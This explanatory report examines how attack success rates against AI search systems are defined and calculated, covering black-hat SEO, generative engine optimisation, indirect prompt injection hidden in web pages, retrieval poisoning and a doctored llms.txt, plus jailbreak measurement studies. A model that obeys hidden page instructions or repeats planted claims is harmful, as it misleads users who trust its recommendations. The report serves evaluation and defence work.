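# Measuring how well AI search systems resist manipulation: baselines, attack success rates and what they show

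## How does AI search work, and where can web content manipulate it?

An AI search system interprets a question, retrieves web pages and uses a large language model to write an answer from them, usually with citations. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews in Google Search all work this way. Older search engines return a ranked list of links for the reader to compare, while an AI search system compares the pages for the reader and often makes a recommendation.

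Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to manipulate AI search. *Manipulation* here means publishing or altering web content so that an AI search system shows, cites or recommends what the publisher wants. Researchers have started to measure how often such attempts succeed, and their results vary widely. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) recorded an attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed under a stated rule) of 0.0% for one language model and 31.4% for another under the same attacks. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier attacks with reported success rates of around 80%, and argue that the tests behind such figures made the attacks look too effective. Some of this variation reflects real differences between systems, but a good deal of it comes from what the researchers counted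 and from the *baseline*, the result against which they compared an attacked search.

### One question, from typing to answer

Suppose someone asks an AI search system, "What is the best air purifier for a small bedroom?", and the maker of a mediocre purifier wants the system to recommend its product.

The system may not search at all, because a language model learns enough about air purifiers in training to name a few. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. How often a search happens varies widely. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, cites one experiment in which 57.8% of ChatGPT runs involved no web search. In another, Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of trending queries overall but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.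 The manufacturer has almost no influence over whether the system searches, since the user picks the wording and the operator picks the settings. If the answer draws only on training, a page published yesterday cannot affect it.

If the system does search, it usually rewrites the query first. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ten AI search products and found that eight clearly do this. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might turn a long question about cancer drugs that target CCR8 into "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then send more specific queries after seeing the first results. Google describes a similar step called *query fan-out*, in which a question about a lawn full of weeds sets off several searches at once, including "best herbicides for lawns". The purifier question might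 become "quiet air purifier small room reviews". The manufacturer never sees these rewritten queries, but can guess them and write pages to match. Google treats creating a separate page for every such variation as spam if the main purpose is to manipulate results.

The rewritten queries then go to a search index. AI Overviews use Google's own index, while ChatGPT may query Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. Publishers have the most ways to influence the system at this step. The manufacturer controls whether crawlers, the programs that collect pages for an index, may visit its site, and it writes the title, headings, description and text that the index matches against the query. It can also arrange for links and mentions on other sites. Google is testing a switch that lets site owners keep their pages out of AI answers, according to its *New opportunities,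 control and insights for website owners*.

Fetching returns more pages than the language model will use, so many systems re-rank them with a slower, more thorough model and keep only the top results. In the test system that Yin and colleagues built on Amazon product data, a *retriever* supplied ten products, a *re-ranker* passed on the best five, and a *generator*, the language model that writes the answer, recommended three. A product's manufacturer can influence the re-ranker only through what is on the product's page. A page that the re-ranker passes on has *exposure*, meaning that the generator reads it.

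The language model then receives the user's question, the operator's instructions and the text of the remaining pages in one input. Persuasive claims, apparent agreement between several sites or a command hidden in a page can influence its answer at this point. But the answer may still ignore the attacker's product or claim, mention it in passing or warn against it. Chen, Ren and colleagues therefore measure *endorsement*, which requires the final answer to recommend the product or present the claim as true.

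The last step is citation. Pages with clear, quotable passages are more likely to be cited. But a citation is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the answer may cite the manufacturer's page for a noise level and still recommend a rival. Citations can also be wrong. A 2023 audit that Martinez reviews found that only 74.5% of citations in four early AI search systems supported the statement they were attached to.

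These steps multiply. Martinez writes the chance that an answer cites a page as

P(cited) = P(search runs) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval).

With invented values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, the product is 0.04, or 4%. If the manufacturer rewrites the page so that the model cites it every time it comes up, the chance rises only to 8%. If the rewrite also makes the page harder to find, so that the middle term falls from 0.1 to 0.04, the chance drops to 3.2%, lower than before the rewrite. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran rewritten pages through every stage and found that changes to the body text alone tended to push pages out of the retrieval results. Martinez gives the average loss as about 9% of appearances in the top 20 and 6% of final citations.

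### Why experiments often leave the live web

Engineers call this process of retrieving documents and then writing an answer from them *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Google also uses the word *grounding*. RAG is meant to give the model current material and let the reader check the source. The documents don't have to come from the web, and might be a hospital's guidelines, a shop's catalogue, or a set of pages on a researcher's disk.

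Many experiments search pages stored on the researcher's disk because results from the live web keep changing. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same prompts and found that the cited sources changed from day to day. The brands in the answers were only slightly steadier. In three product categories, the overlap between runs was 0.45–0.59 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number that appear in either. If recommendations can change from one day to the next without an attack, a change after an attack is hard to interpret. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) adds that changing and opaque search services make it hard to compare systems fairly or measure the retriever's contribution. Stored pages also avoid an ethical problem, since a fake product page on the live web can mislead real shoppers.

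The stored collections vary widely in size. *AgentWebBench* (2026) uses around 87 million pages from the English part of a 2022 crawl, while Kim and colleagues use 171,003. Both run a retriever over the collection, so an altered page may not be retrieved. Other experiments skip this step. In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues gave a language model the top five Google results for each question and altered one, so the model always received the altered page.

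Yin and colleagues call this second design a *frozen context*, and they ran the same attacks both ways. When they put each altered document back into the index and searched again, about a fifth of the documents no longer made the retriever's top ten. One attack appended a standard block of instructions to the product description. It got the product recommended in 41% of cases with a frozen context, but in only 12% in the full system with keyword-based retrieval, because the instructions diluted the text that made the page match the query. Retrieval doesn't always weaken an attack, though. An attack whose text repeated the user's query did slightly better in the full system than with a frozen context.

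### Four families of manipulation

Black-hat search engine optimisation (SEO) is the oldest family of manipulation techniques. SEO is anything a site owner does to rank higher in search results. Much of it is legitimate, but black-hat SEO breaks the search engine's rules. Familiar forms include keyword stuffing, link farms (networks of sites that exist to link to each other) and *cloaking* (showing one page to the search engine and another to visitors). Google classes all of these as spam. Its spam policy has explicitly covered AI answers since 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

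Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term *generative engine optimisation* (GEO) for rewriting a page so that AI answers give it more space. Their own methods were mild, such as adding statistics, quotations and references. GEO can amount to an attack, depending on what the publisher adds. Martinez would ask whether the facts remain true, the evidence is real, the page hides commands meant for the model, and the publisher discloses a commercial interest. By these criteria, a purifier page may add a genuine laboratory result but not one from an invented laboratory.

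*Prompt injection* places instructions to the language model inside the text it processes, such as a command to list one product first. Researchers call the injection indirect when the instructions come from a web page rather than from the user, and the publisher can hide them from human visitors. The attack works because language models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 37 papers on such attacks and finds that 23 rely on manual design or on exploiting meaning, and do not automatically search for the most effective wording.

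Poisoning means planting false content in the collection from which a system retrieves. Chen, Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few planted passages were enough to make a model repeat a falsehood chosen by the attacker. In such experiments the attacker writes directly into the collection, but on the open web an attacker has to publish content and hope that the system retrieves it. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the other topics the researchers tried did not catch on.

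Researchers use these labels in overlapping ways, so two papers on "GEO attacks" may have tested quite different things. Yin and colleagues treat prompt injection as the black-hat branch of GEO, and a fabricated review could be classed as either GEO or poisoning.

### One result, three numbers

Imagine that a researcher puts 100 questions about air purifiers to an AI search system. Without any attack, the answers recommend the target purifier 5 times. With the attack page in place, they recommend it 12 times. There are at least three correct ways to report this:

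- The absolute rate under attack is 12 ÷ 100 = 12%.
- The difference is 12% − 5% = 7 percentage points.
- The ratio is 12% ÷ 5% = 2.4, so the system recommends the product 2.4 times as often.

The absolute rate is how often shoppers see the product recommended after the attack, but it includes recommendations the product would have won anyway. The difference between that rate and the baseline removes those and estimates what the attack added. The ratio of the two rates hides how high the baseline was. Rises from 0.5% to 1.2% and from 25% to 60% both make a recommendation 2.4 times as frequent, though the first adds 0.7 percentage points and the second adds 35. Someone selling the attack would quote the ratio, while the company that runs the search system would probably prefer the difference.

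The best-known figure in the field comes from Aggarwal and colleagues, who reported that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez explains that this figure mainly reflects a page's share of the answer text, weighted by position, which rose from 19.3% to 27.2% after quotations were added. That is an increase of 7.9 percentage points, or about 41% in relative terms. Marketers have since turned the figure into a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. Martinez recommends publishing absolute and relative effects together.

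Chen, Hong and colleagues built a test set called SEO-Bench from 1,000 pairs, each made up of a search query and a black-hat page that had appeared in Google's results for it. They then ran the queries on nine AI search systems. Their abstract gives both an absolute rate and a ratio. Their first main claim is that such systems block 99.78% of traditional black-hat SEO attacks, or all but about two in a thousand. They calculated this figure from the filtering at successive stages.

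For the second claim, the researchers built 450 websites and tested new page designs, excluding prompt injection. They report that two designs double the baseline manipulation rate, but the abstract does not give that baseline. One design stuffs the page with guesses at the rewritten queries. The other splits the text into shorter segments, which is close to the "chunking" that Google tells site owners they can ignore. The study therefore describes AI search as almost immune to decades of accumulated spam techniques, but open to manipulation through a change as simple as shortening text segments.

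## What does an attack success rate measure?

Chen, Hong and colleagues reported that AI search systems block 99.78% of traditional search spam. They counted an attack as successful if the final answer listed the attacker's link among its references, whether the answer praised the linked site or warned against it. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the 99.78% figure as "target survival, not semantic harm". Other researchers use the same term, attack success rate (ASR), but count different outcomes, so an ASR of 10% under a strict definition of success can be worse for users than an ASR of 50% under a loose one.

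### Six outcomes

An attack on AI search can have several outcomes, roughly in this order:

1. The system retrieves the attacker's page.
2. The answer cites the page.
3. The attacker's product ranks higher in the answer than it would have otherwise.
4. The answer mentions the attacker's claim.
5. The answer endorses the claim, by presenting it as true or recommending the product.
6. The user acts on the answer, for instance by buying the product.

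*Agent Skill Security* (2026) reports an ASR for the retrieval of skills, which are add-on packages that AI agents find and install. Searching a catalogue of skills works much like searching web pages. Across 440 queries, malicious skills stuffed with generic keywords had an ASR of 12.27%. Ordinary, harmless skills came up 31.82% of the time, so the keyword stuffing seems to have made the malicious skills harder to find, and the attacker would probably have done better with a plain description. Without this comparison, the ASR could be mistaken for a modest success.

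In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) rewrote web pages with seven GEO methods and counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page as a supporting source. Without a defence, this happened in 50.32% of answers, averaged over five language models. They also had a language model score the page's influence on each answer from 0 to 100, and the average was 35.95. Although both measures come from the same answers, which model is most vulnerable depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest citation rate (52.92%, against 52.76% for Kimi K2.7 Code), while Kimi had the highest influence score (39.89 against 38.72). These gaps are too small to matter much in practice.

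CORE, a ranking study described by the University of Illinois, measures a "Promotion Success Rate" for products in 15 categories. This rate depends on how far a product has to climb before the researchers count a success. Moving from ninth place to eighth does little for a seller if shoppers only look at the first three products.

Chen, Ren and colleagues use a language model to judge endorsement. A neutral mention counts as a failed attack, but a recommendation counts as a success even if a generic caveat follows it, such as advice to consult a professional.

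Few search studies follow users any further. The closest evidence comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. When a conventional search page ranked sponsored books near the top, participants chose one 22.4% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised this to 26.8%. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, the figure was 61.2%.

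In that experiment the platform itself steered users, which a web attacker cannot do, so the 61.2% can't be used to predict how many people would buy a product because of a manipulated page. But the wording of the recommendation mattered far more than its position, which suggests that endorsement predicts what users will do better than ranking does.

The outcomes don't always follow one another. Qian and colleagues gave a language model correct information for 24 factual questions, along with a doctored llms.txt, a file in which a website describes its pages for AI systems. The model adopted the attacker's false fact in at least 21 of the 24 answers. Eight of those answers cited a legitimate page that contradicted them. A researcher who looked only at citations could easily have mistaken these eight for sound answers.

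An ASR depends on which attempts are in the denominator as well as on how many succeed. Qian and colleagues retrace one attack from the study by Yin and colleagues, who made 200 attempts with a keyword-based retriever. The attacked document was retrieved in 91.0% of attempts and remained after re-ranking in 62.5%, and the attack succeeded in the final answer in 48.0%. Of the 125 attempts that reached the language model, 96 succeeded, or 77%. A researcher could truthfully report 91%, 48% or 77% for this one attack. Chen, Ren and colleagues assume that the attacker's page is already among the search results, so their ASRs are closer in kind to the 77%. For this reason, Qian and colleagues state a denominator for each type of attack and advise against ranking rates from designs that aren't comparable.

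### One answer, eight verdicts

Suppose the maker of an invented air purifier, the Quill 3, publishes a page claiming that it is the quietest purifier on the market. In a clean run, the AI search system recommends a rival, the Alder 2, along with two other models, and leaves out the Quill. With the page in place, the system answers:

"The Alder 2 is the best choice for most small bedrooms [1, 2]. If you need something smaller, the Quill 3 is worth considering. Its maker calls it the quietest purifier on the market [3], but I found no independent tests that confirm this."

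| Rule for success | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieves the page | Success | The answer draws on it |
| The answer cites the page | Success | It is source 3 |
| The product ranks higher than in the clean run | Success | It was absent and is now second |
| The product ranks first | Failure | The Alder 2 does |
| The answer mentions the claim | Success | It repeats "the quietest purifier on the market" |
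| The answer recommends the product, caveats allowed | Success | It tells the reader to "consider the Quill 3" |
| The answer presents the claim as true | Failure | It attributes the claim to the maker and doubts it |
| The user buys the product | Unknown | Nobody has followed the user |

The two rules about endorsement disagree because one is about the product and the other about the claim. Chen, Ren and colleagues would probably record a success, since one of their examples of endorsement is a suggestion to consider a product but try a demo first. They also use a scale that shows partial shifts a yes-or-no rate would hide. On this scale, 0 means that the answer fully matches a correct reference answer and 1 means that the attacker's target has replaced it. The Quill answer would score about 0.5, their value for an answer that offers the attacker's product as a hedged option alongside the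 standard advice.

All of these rules are reasonable. A company worried about spam links would care about citations, while a consumer watchdog would probably care most about the false claim. But if one researcher tests system A with the citation rule and another tests system B with the last endorsement rule, the first could report an ASR of 100% and the second 0%, even if the two systems give identical answers.

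### What the rate is an estimate of

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked when two ASRs can be meaningfully compared. Their data come from *jailbreaking*, in which someone tries to get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. They did not test any AI search systems, but their argument applies to any test that reduces a set of attacks to one percentage.

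They start with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. These figures describe the patients in the trial. Saying that the new treatment is better makes a claim about other patients, and assumes that three-year survival is a good measure of "better". Likewise, if one attack has an ASR of 0.65 and another has 0.40, the first did better in this test, but whether it is the more effective attack depends on what the two numbers are estimates of.

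In their framework, three choices fix the quantity that an ASR estimates:

- **The success rule** defines which responses really count as a success for the attacker.
- **The distribution of goals** describes which goals attackers have and how common each one is.
- **The conditions** cover what the attacker knows and controls, how many attempts are allowed and how the system is set up.

The true rate, written *a* here, is then

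a = P(an attack on a randomly drawn goal meets the success rule under the stated conditions).

Researchers estimate *a* indirectly, using a judge in place of the success rule and a finite list of test cases in place of the distribution of goals. They must also decide how to combine several attempts at the same goal into one verdict.

The choice of goals can change the result considerably. Chen, Ren and colleagues recorded an ASR of 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model they tested, using equal numbers of questions about law, consumer technology, finance and health. The ASR was 43.9% for law, 37.9% for technology, 24.2% for finance and 19.7% for health. If 70% of the questions had been about health and 10% about each of the other subjects, the overall ASR would have been about 24%, with the same model and attacks. An equal split is reasonable for a test, but real users are unlikely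 to divide their questions that way.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. The first is *conceptual coherence*: it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients take part. The second is *measurement validity*: each ASR must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Confidence intervals can't show that either condition is met, because they only describe how much a result might vary with the sample.

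Comparing the 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash with the 99.78% from Chen, Hong and colleagues would fail the test of conceptual coherence. The 99.78% is a blocking rate, so about 0.22% of attacks succeeded. Those successes were links to old-fashioned spam pages that first had to be retrieved. The 31.4% counts endorsements of invented brands whose pages the researchers had placed among the search results. It is roughly 140 times the 0.22%, but because the two rates count different outcomes of different attacks, that ratio is almost no evidence of which system is safer.

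A study can also fail the second condition through its choice of test cases. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreaking study. That study had reported success rates above 0.80 on a category called political activities. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the provider's policy for one of the ten prompts in that category. Because they judged seven of the others borderline and two clearly harmless, a high success rate on these prompts is weak evidence of danger.

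GEO tests face a similar difficulty. The rewritten pages that Li and colleagues used keep the facts of the originals, so an answer that cites one may still be accurate. Their citation rate is a sensible measure of unfair visibility, but many of the successes it counts may be harmless if the concern is misinformation.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

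1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, this comes to 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten, 39.5% for fifty and 98% for 392. The increase comes entirely from the number of attempts, since the system and the attack are unchanged.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. One method had an ASR of 0.31 and the other 0.89, and the original researchers concluded that the second was more effective. But they judged the first method on a single response per prompt. For the second, they generated 392 responses per prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, which is very nearly a test of whether any of the 392 succeeded. The second method may still be more effective, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

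Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works. They sent unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier evaluation on the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. The test also used the same 160 prompts, some of them harmless requests, which probably raised the 83% figure. Even so, a new attack that gets many attempts should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

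The formula can mislead when applied to an average, because the average can hide differences in difficulty between goals. For example, 100 goals might have an average success probability of 1% per attempt. If every goal has a 1% chance, an attacker who tries each one 392 times will achieve about 98 of them. If one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but the attacker will achieve only one goal, however many attempts they make.

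Chouldechova and colleagues found that as they made a model's responses more random, the attack success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest randomness settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts still rose, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a way to handle this variation. The method fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1, to the results of a small number of attempts per prompt. It then estimates the ASR for a much larger number, N. For large N, the share of goals that still resist is approximately

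1 − ASR(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where α and β describe the shape of the curve and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The resisting share shrinks much more slowly than it would if every goal were equally hard. With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, for example, the average chance of success per attempt is again 1%, but 392 attempts succeed on only about two-thirds of goals. With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many attempts to halve the number of goals that resist.

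In AI search, the right number of attempts depends on whose risk we want to know. For a shopper who asks once about air purifiers, the risk is the one-attempt rate. The maker of the Quill 3 gets a new attempt whenever anyone asks, and may be content if one shopper in a hundred sees it recommended. A researcher who wants to know whether an attack can ever work has good reason to make many attempts, but should report how many they made and the one-attempt rate.

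Repeating a query even a few times raises the chance that an attack succeeds at least once. Chen, Hong and colleagues ran each query three times on each system. If each run had an independent 0.22% chance of success, about 0.66% of queries would have at least one success in three runs.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The examples so far assume that the judge is always right. Two numbers describe how a real judge performs. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes.

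If a fraction *a* of attacks really succeed, the judge correctly counts TPR × a of all attacks. The remaining 1 − a really fail, and the judge wrongly adds FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. In their example, half of all attacks really succeed on each system, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASR is nevertheless 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

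| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on system A and counts more failed attacks as successes on system B. Neither reporting that the judge is "80% accurate" nor using the same judge for both systems would reveal this difference.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite jailbreaking researchers who found that their judges often mistook one particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Search researchers can have the same problem when they score saved answers with both text matching and a judge.

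False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare, as they often are in AI search. Suppose an AI search system really endorses the attacker's product in 1% of answers. The judge catches 90% of these endorsements and has a false positive rate of 2%. Out of 10,000 answers:

- 100 really endorse the product, and the judge counts 90 of them.
- 9,900 do not, and the judge wrongly counts 198 of them.

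The reported ASR is 288 ÷ 10,000, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. If the operator then adds a defence that halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported ASR falls only to about 2.4%, a reduction of about 15%. Even a system that never endorsed the product would have a reported ASR of 2%.

If the judge's error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

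a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate. But when the true rate is this low, a small error in the assumed false positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the researcher assumes 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimate becomes 1.6%, and if they assume 2.5%, it becomes 0.4%. To correct a rate this small, a researcher would need to check a great many of the judge's decisions by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

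Some answers can't be clearly scored as either safe or manipulated. In the llms.txt experiment, Qian and colleagues scored answers automatically against fixed lists of accepted wordings, and one answer to the doctored file matched none of them. They reported the attack success rate as a range, 21 to 22 out of 24 (87.5% to 91.7%), because counting the unclear answer as safe would have favoured the system.

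Chen, Ren and colleagues' judge wrongly reported one endorsement in 572 clean runs, where no answer could contain a real success for the attacker. This is a false positive rate of about 0.17%. At that rate, the 264 attacked answers from each model would produce about half a false success on average. This is negligible beside the 83 successes recorded for Gemini 3 Flash, but not beside the two recorded for GPT-5.4-mini. The judge was also GPT-5.4-mini, so it may have favoured its own answers. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample of those answers again, and the two judges agreed on every one.

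The clean runs were probably an easy test for the judge, though. Most of the attacker's brands were invented, so an answer written without the attack page was unlikely to name them. A judge is more likely to misjudge an answer that names the product, discusses its supposed advantages and then advises against it. Clean runs also can't be used to estimate the true positive rate, because they contain no real endorsements for the judge to miss.

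## How are filtering rates calculated from one stage to the next?

Chen, Hong and colleagues calculated their 99.78% from the *filtering rates* at three stages. A stage's filtering rate is the share of attacks entering it that do not leave it. The researchers averaged each stage's rate over nine AI search systems and multiplied the averages together. The result is close to what dividing failed attacks by total attempts would give, but the stage rates depend on how the researchers filled in missing data and what they counted as a block.

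### Three rates, one headline

An attack in SEO-Bench can fail because the system doesn't search (the understanding stage), because the search doesn't return the black-hat page paired with the query (retrieval), or because the final references leave the page out (summarising). The study calls the three filtering rates "resilience" and defines them roughly as follows:

U = queries that led to no search ÷ all queries

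R = searches that did not return the attack page ÷ all queries that led to a search

S = retrieved attack pages missing from the final references ÷ all retrieved attack pages

Each denominator contains only the attacks that got that far. The share of all attacks that survive is therefore (1 − U) × (1 − R) × (1 − S). The nine-system averages are 15.7% for U, 98.2% for R and 85.2% for S, which gives

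1 − (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148) = 99.78%.

Out of 10,000 attacks, 1,570 would fail because the system never searched. Retrieval would remove another 8,278 and leave 152. Summarising would remove about 129 of those, leaving about 22 attack pages in the references.

Each rate covers only the attacks that reach that stage, so it doesn't reliably show how much the stage contributes overall. Summarising filters 85.2% of the attacks it receives, but these are only 1.3% of the original attacks. A stage's contribution also depends on its position, since an attack that fails at the first stage might well have failed at the second. If every system had searched for every query and the other two averages had stayed the same, the total filtering rate would have fallen by only about 0.04 percentage points.

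### Pages that outsiders could not see

The study gives the following rates for each system. The last column and all recalculations below were calculated for this report from these rounded rates and do not appear in the study.

| System | No search (U) | Filtered at retrieval (R) | Filtered at summarising (S) | Attack pages cited per 1,000 attacks (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.8% | not visible | 100% | 0 |
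| Gemini | 16.3% | not visible | 99.8% | 1.7 |
| Perplexity | 4.6% | 98.2% | 64.7% | 6.1 |
| Komo | 4.2% | 94.9% | 67.3% | 16.0 |
| Open WebUI | 8.1% | 96.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Khoj | 30.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 0 |
| Storm | 0% | 99.8% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| Perplexica | 0% | 100% | nothing left to filter | 0 |
| GPT Researcher | 1.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 15.7% | 98.2% | 85.2% | 2.7 |

The researchers could not see which pages ChatGPT and Gemini retrieved, so neither system has a retrieval rate. The average for the other seven systems is 97.7%. The published average of 98.2% is reproduced only if ChatGPT and Gemini are counted as 100% and included in an average of all nine systems.

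That is the most favourable value possible, and it can't be right for Gemini. Gemini cited a couple of the attack pages, so by the study's definitions at least those pages got through retrieval. ChatGPT cited none, but it may have retrieved some and discarded them. If retrieval had stopped nothing on these two systems, the nine-system average would be 76.0%. The results for the other seven systems make an average near the top of the possible range much more likely, but this is an inference from different products.

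The same two systems also raise the summarising average. Calculating S requires knowing which pages the system retrieved, yet the average includes ChatGPT at 100% and Gemini at 99.8%. The Gemini figure seems to be a share of all attacks. Its rate for one attack type is 99.0%, which fits two citations in 200 attacks but no whole number of citations in the 124 queries that Gemini searched for. So the finding that Gemini's references contained almost no attack pages counts twice, as perfect retrieval and as near-perfect summarising. The researchers left Perplexica out of the summarising average, which is sensible when no page reaches a stage.

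A visible list of retrieved pages may also be incomplete. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. The typical GPT-4o answer had two sites in its search log and cited two. They suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs to the pages the model cited, partly because 7% of GPT-4o's citations did not appear in the logs. If a log is trimmed this way, a page that the model read but did not cite looks like one that the search never found. This makes retrieval look stricter than it is and summarising look more lenient. *From Prompt to Recommendation*, a 2026 model of the stages of AI search, also warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval.

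OpenAI now documents a "sources" field that returns every URL the model consulted, often more than it cites. Anyone repeating the SEO-Bench test could use this field to supply the missing data for ChatGPT.

### Averaging ratios

The final references are visible for all nine systems, so the overall block rate can be calculated without the missing retrieval rates. Multiplying the pass rates within each system first and then averaging the nine results shows that about 0.27% of attacks survive, so the systems block 99.73%. That means about 22% more successful attacks than a block rate of 99.78%. If Gemini's 99.8% is a share of all attacks, the overall block rate is 99.72%.

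The two methods disagree because a system that is weak at one stage may also be weak at another. Suppose system A lets through 20% of the attacks that reach each of two stages, while system B lets through none. The average pass rate is 10% at each stage, and multiplying these averages gives 1%. Calculated separately, however, A lets through 4% of attacks overall and B lets through none, for an average of 2%. Komo, a small commercial AI search engine, resembles system A. Its retrieval stage has the highest pass rate of the seven systems, and its summarising stage has one of the highest.

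The error can be much larger than it is here. Yin and colleagues could follow every attacked document through their whole test system. With the keyword-based retriever, their seven attacks succeeded in 21.4% of cases on average. Averaging each stage's pass rate over the seven attacks and then multiplying the averages would have given 16.6%.

A second problem is that the average weights every system equally, however few pages it had to judge. Storm searched for all 1,000 queries and filtered out 99.8% of the attack pages at retrieval, which left about two. It apparently cited one of them, which gives its 50% filtering rate. Komo's 67.3% is based on about 49 pages, of which it cited 16. The published method puts the share of surviving attacks at 0.22%, but the result would have been 0.13% if Storm had cited neither page and 0.32% if it had cited both. In a direct count of 9,000 attacks, one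 page changes the result by only about 0.01 percentage points.

Pooling the pages avoids this. Across the seven systems with visible retrieval, roughly 150 attack pages reached the summarising stage and 23 survived it, so the pooled filtering rate is about 85%. The published average of 85.2% is close only because its errors happen to cancel. Storm's two pages lower the average, while the figures for ChatGPT and Gemini raise it.

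Averages also hide the worst cases. The study's most successful type of attack is *semantic confusion*, which mixes text copied from a legitimate page with promotion of something illicit. Komo searched for all 200 of these queries, filtered out 83.0% of the pages at retrieval and 73.5% of the rest at summarising:

1 × 0.170 × 0.265 = 0.045.

About 4.5% of the attacks, or nine out of 200, therefore ended in a citation, some 20 times the 0.22% implied by the headline figure. Komo also cited about five cloaked pages and two from link farms, but none that relied on keyword stuffing or redirection. Komo accounts for 16 of the roughly 25 successes in the whole test. For semantic confusion across all nine systems, the study gives a combined filtering rate of 99.58%, which implies that 0.42% of attacks survive. Multiplying the survival rates for each stage within each system, and only then combining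 the systems, gives about 0.8%, nearly double.

Weighting the four commercial systems in the table by their monthly visits lowers the average share of surviving attacks to about 0.04%. The study lists 5.91 billion monthly visits for ChatGPT and 201,000 for Komo. This estimate is very rough because many ChatGPT visits involve no search. It is still probably closer to the risk for a typical user in 2025, but Komo's own rate of 1.6% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Komo.

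The formulas also contain no term for the three runs of each query, so it is unclear how the researchers scored an attack that succeeded in one run and failed in the other two.

### Is it resistance if the system doesn't search?

ChatGPT has a perfect score in the table, but it ran no search for 75.8% of the queries. The researchers read those answers and found that ChatGPT had refused 30.6% of these queries on safety grounds and misread the other 69.4% as statements rather than searches. Out of 1,000 queries, ChatGPT refused about 232, misread about 526 and ran a search for 242. Gemini refused about 110 and misread about 53.

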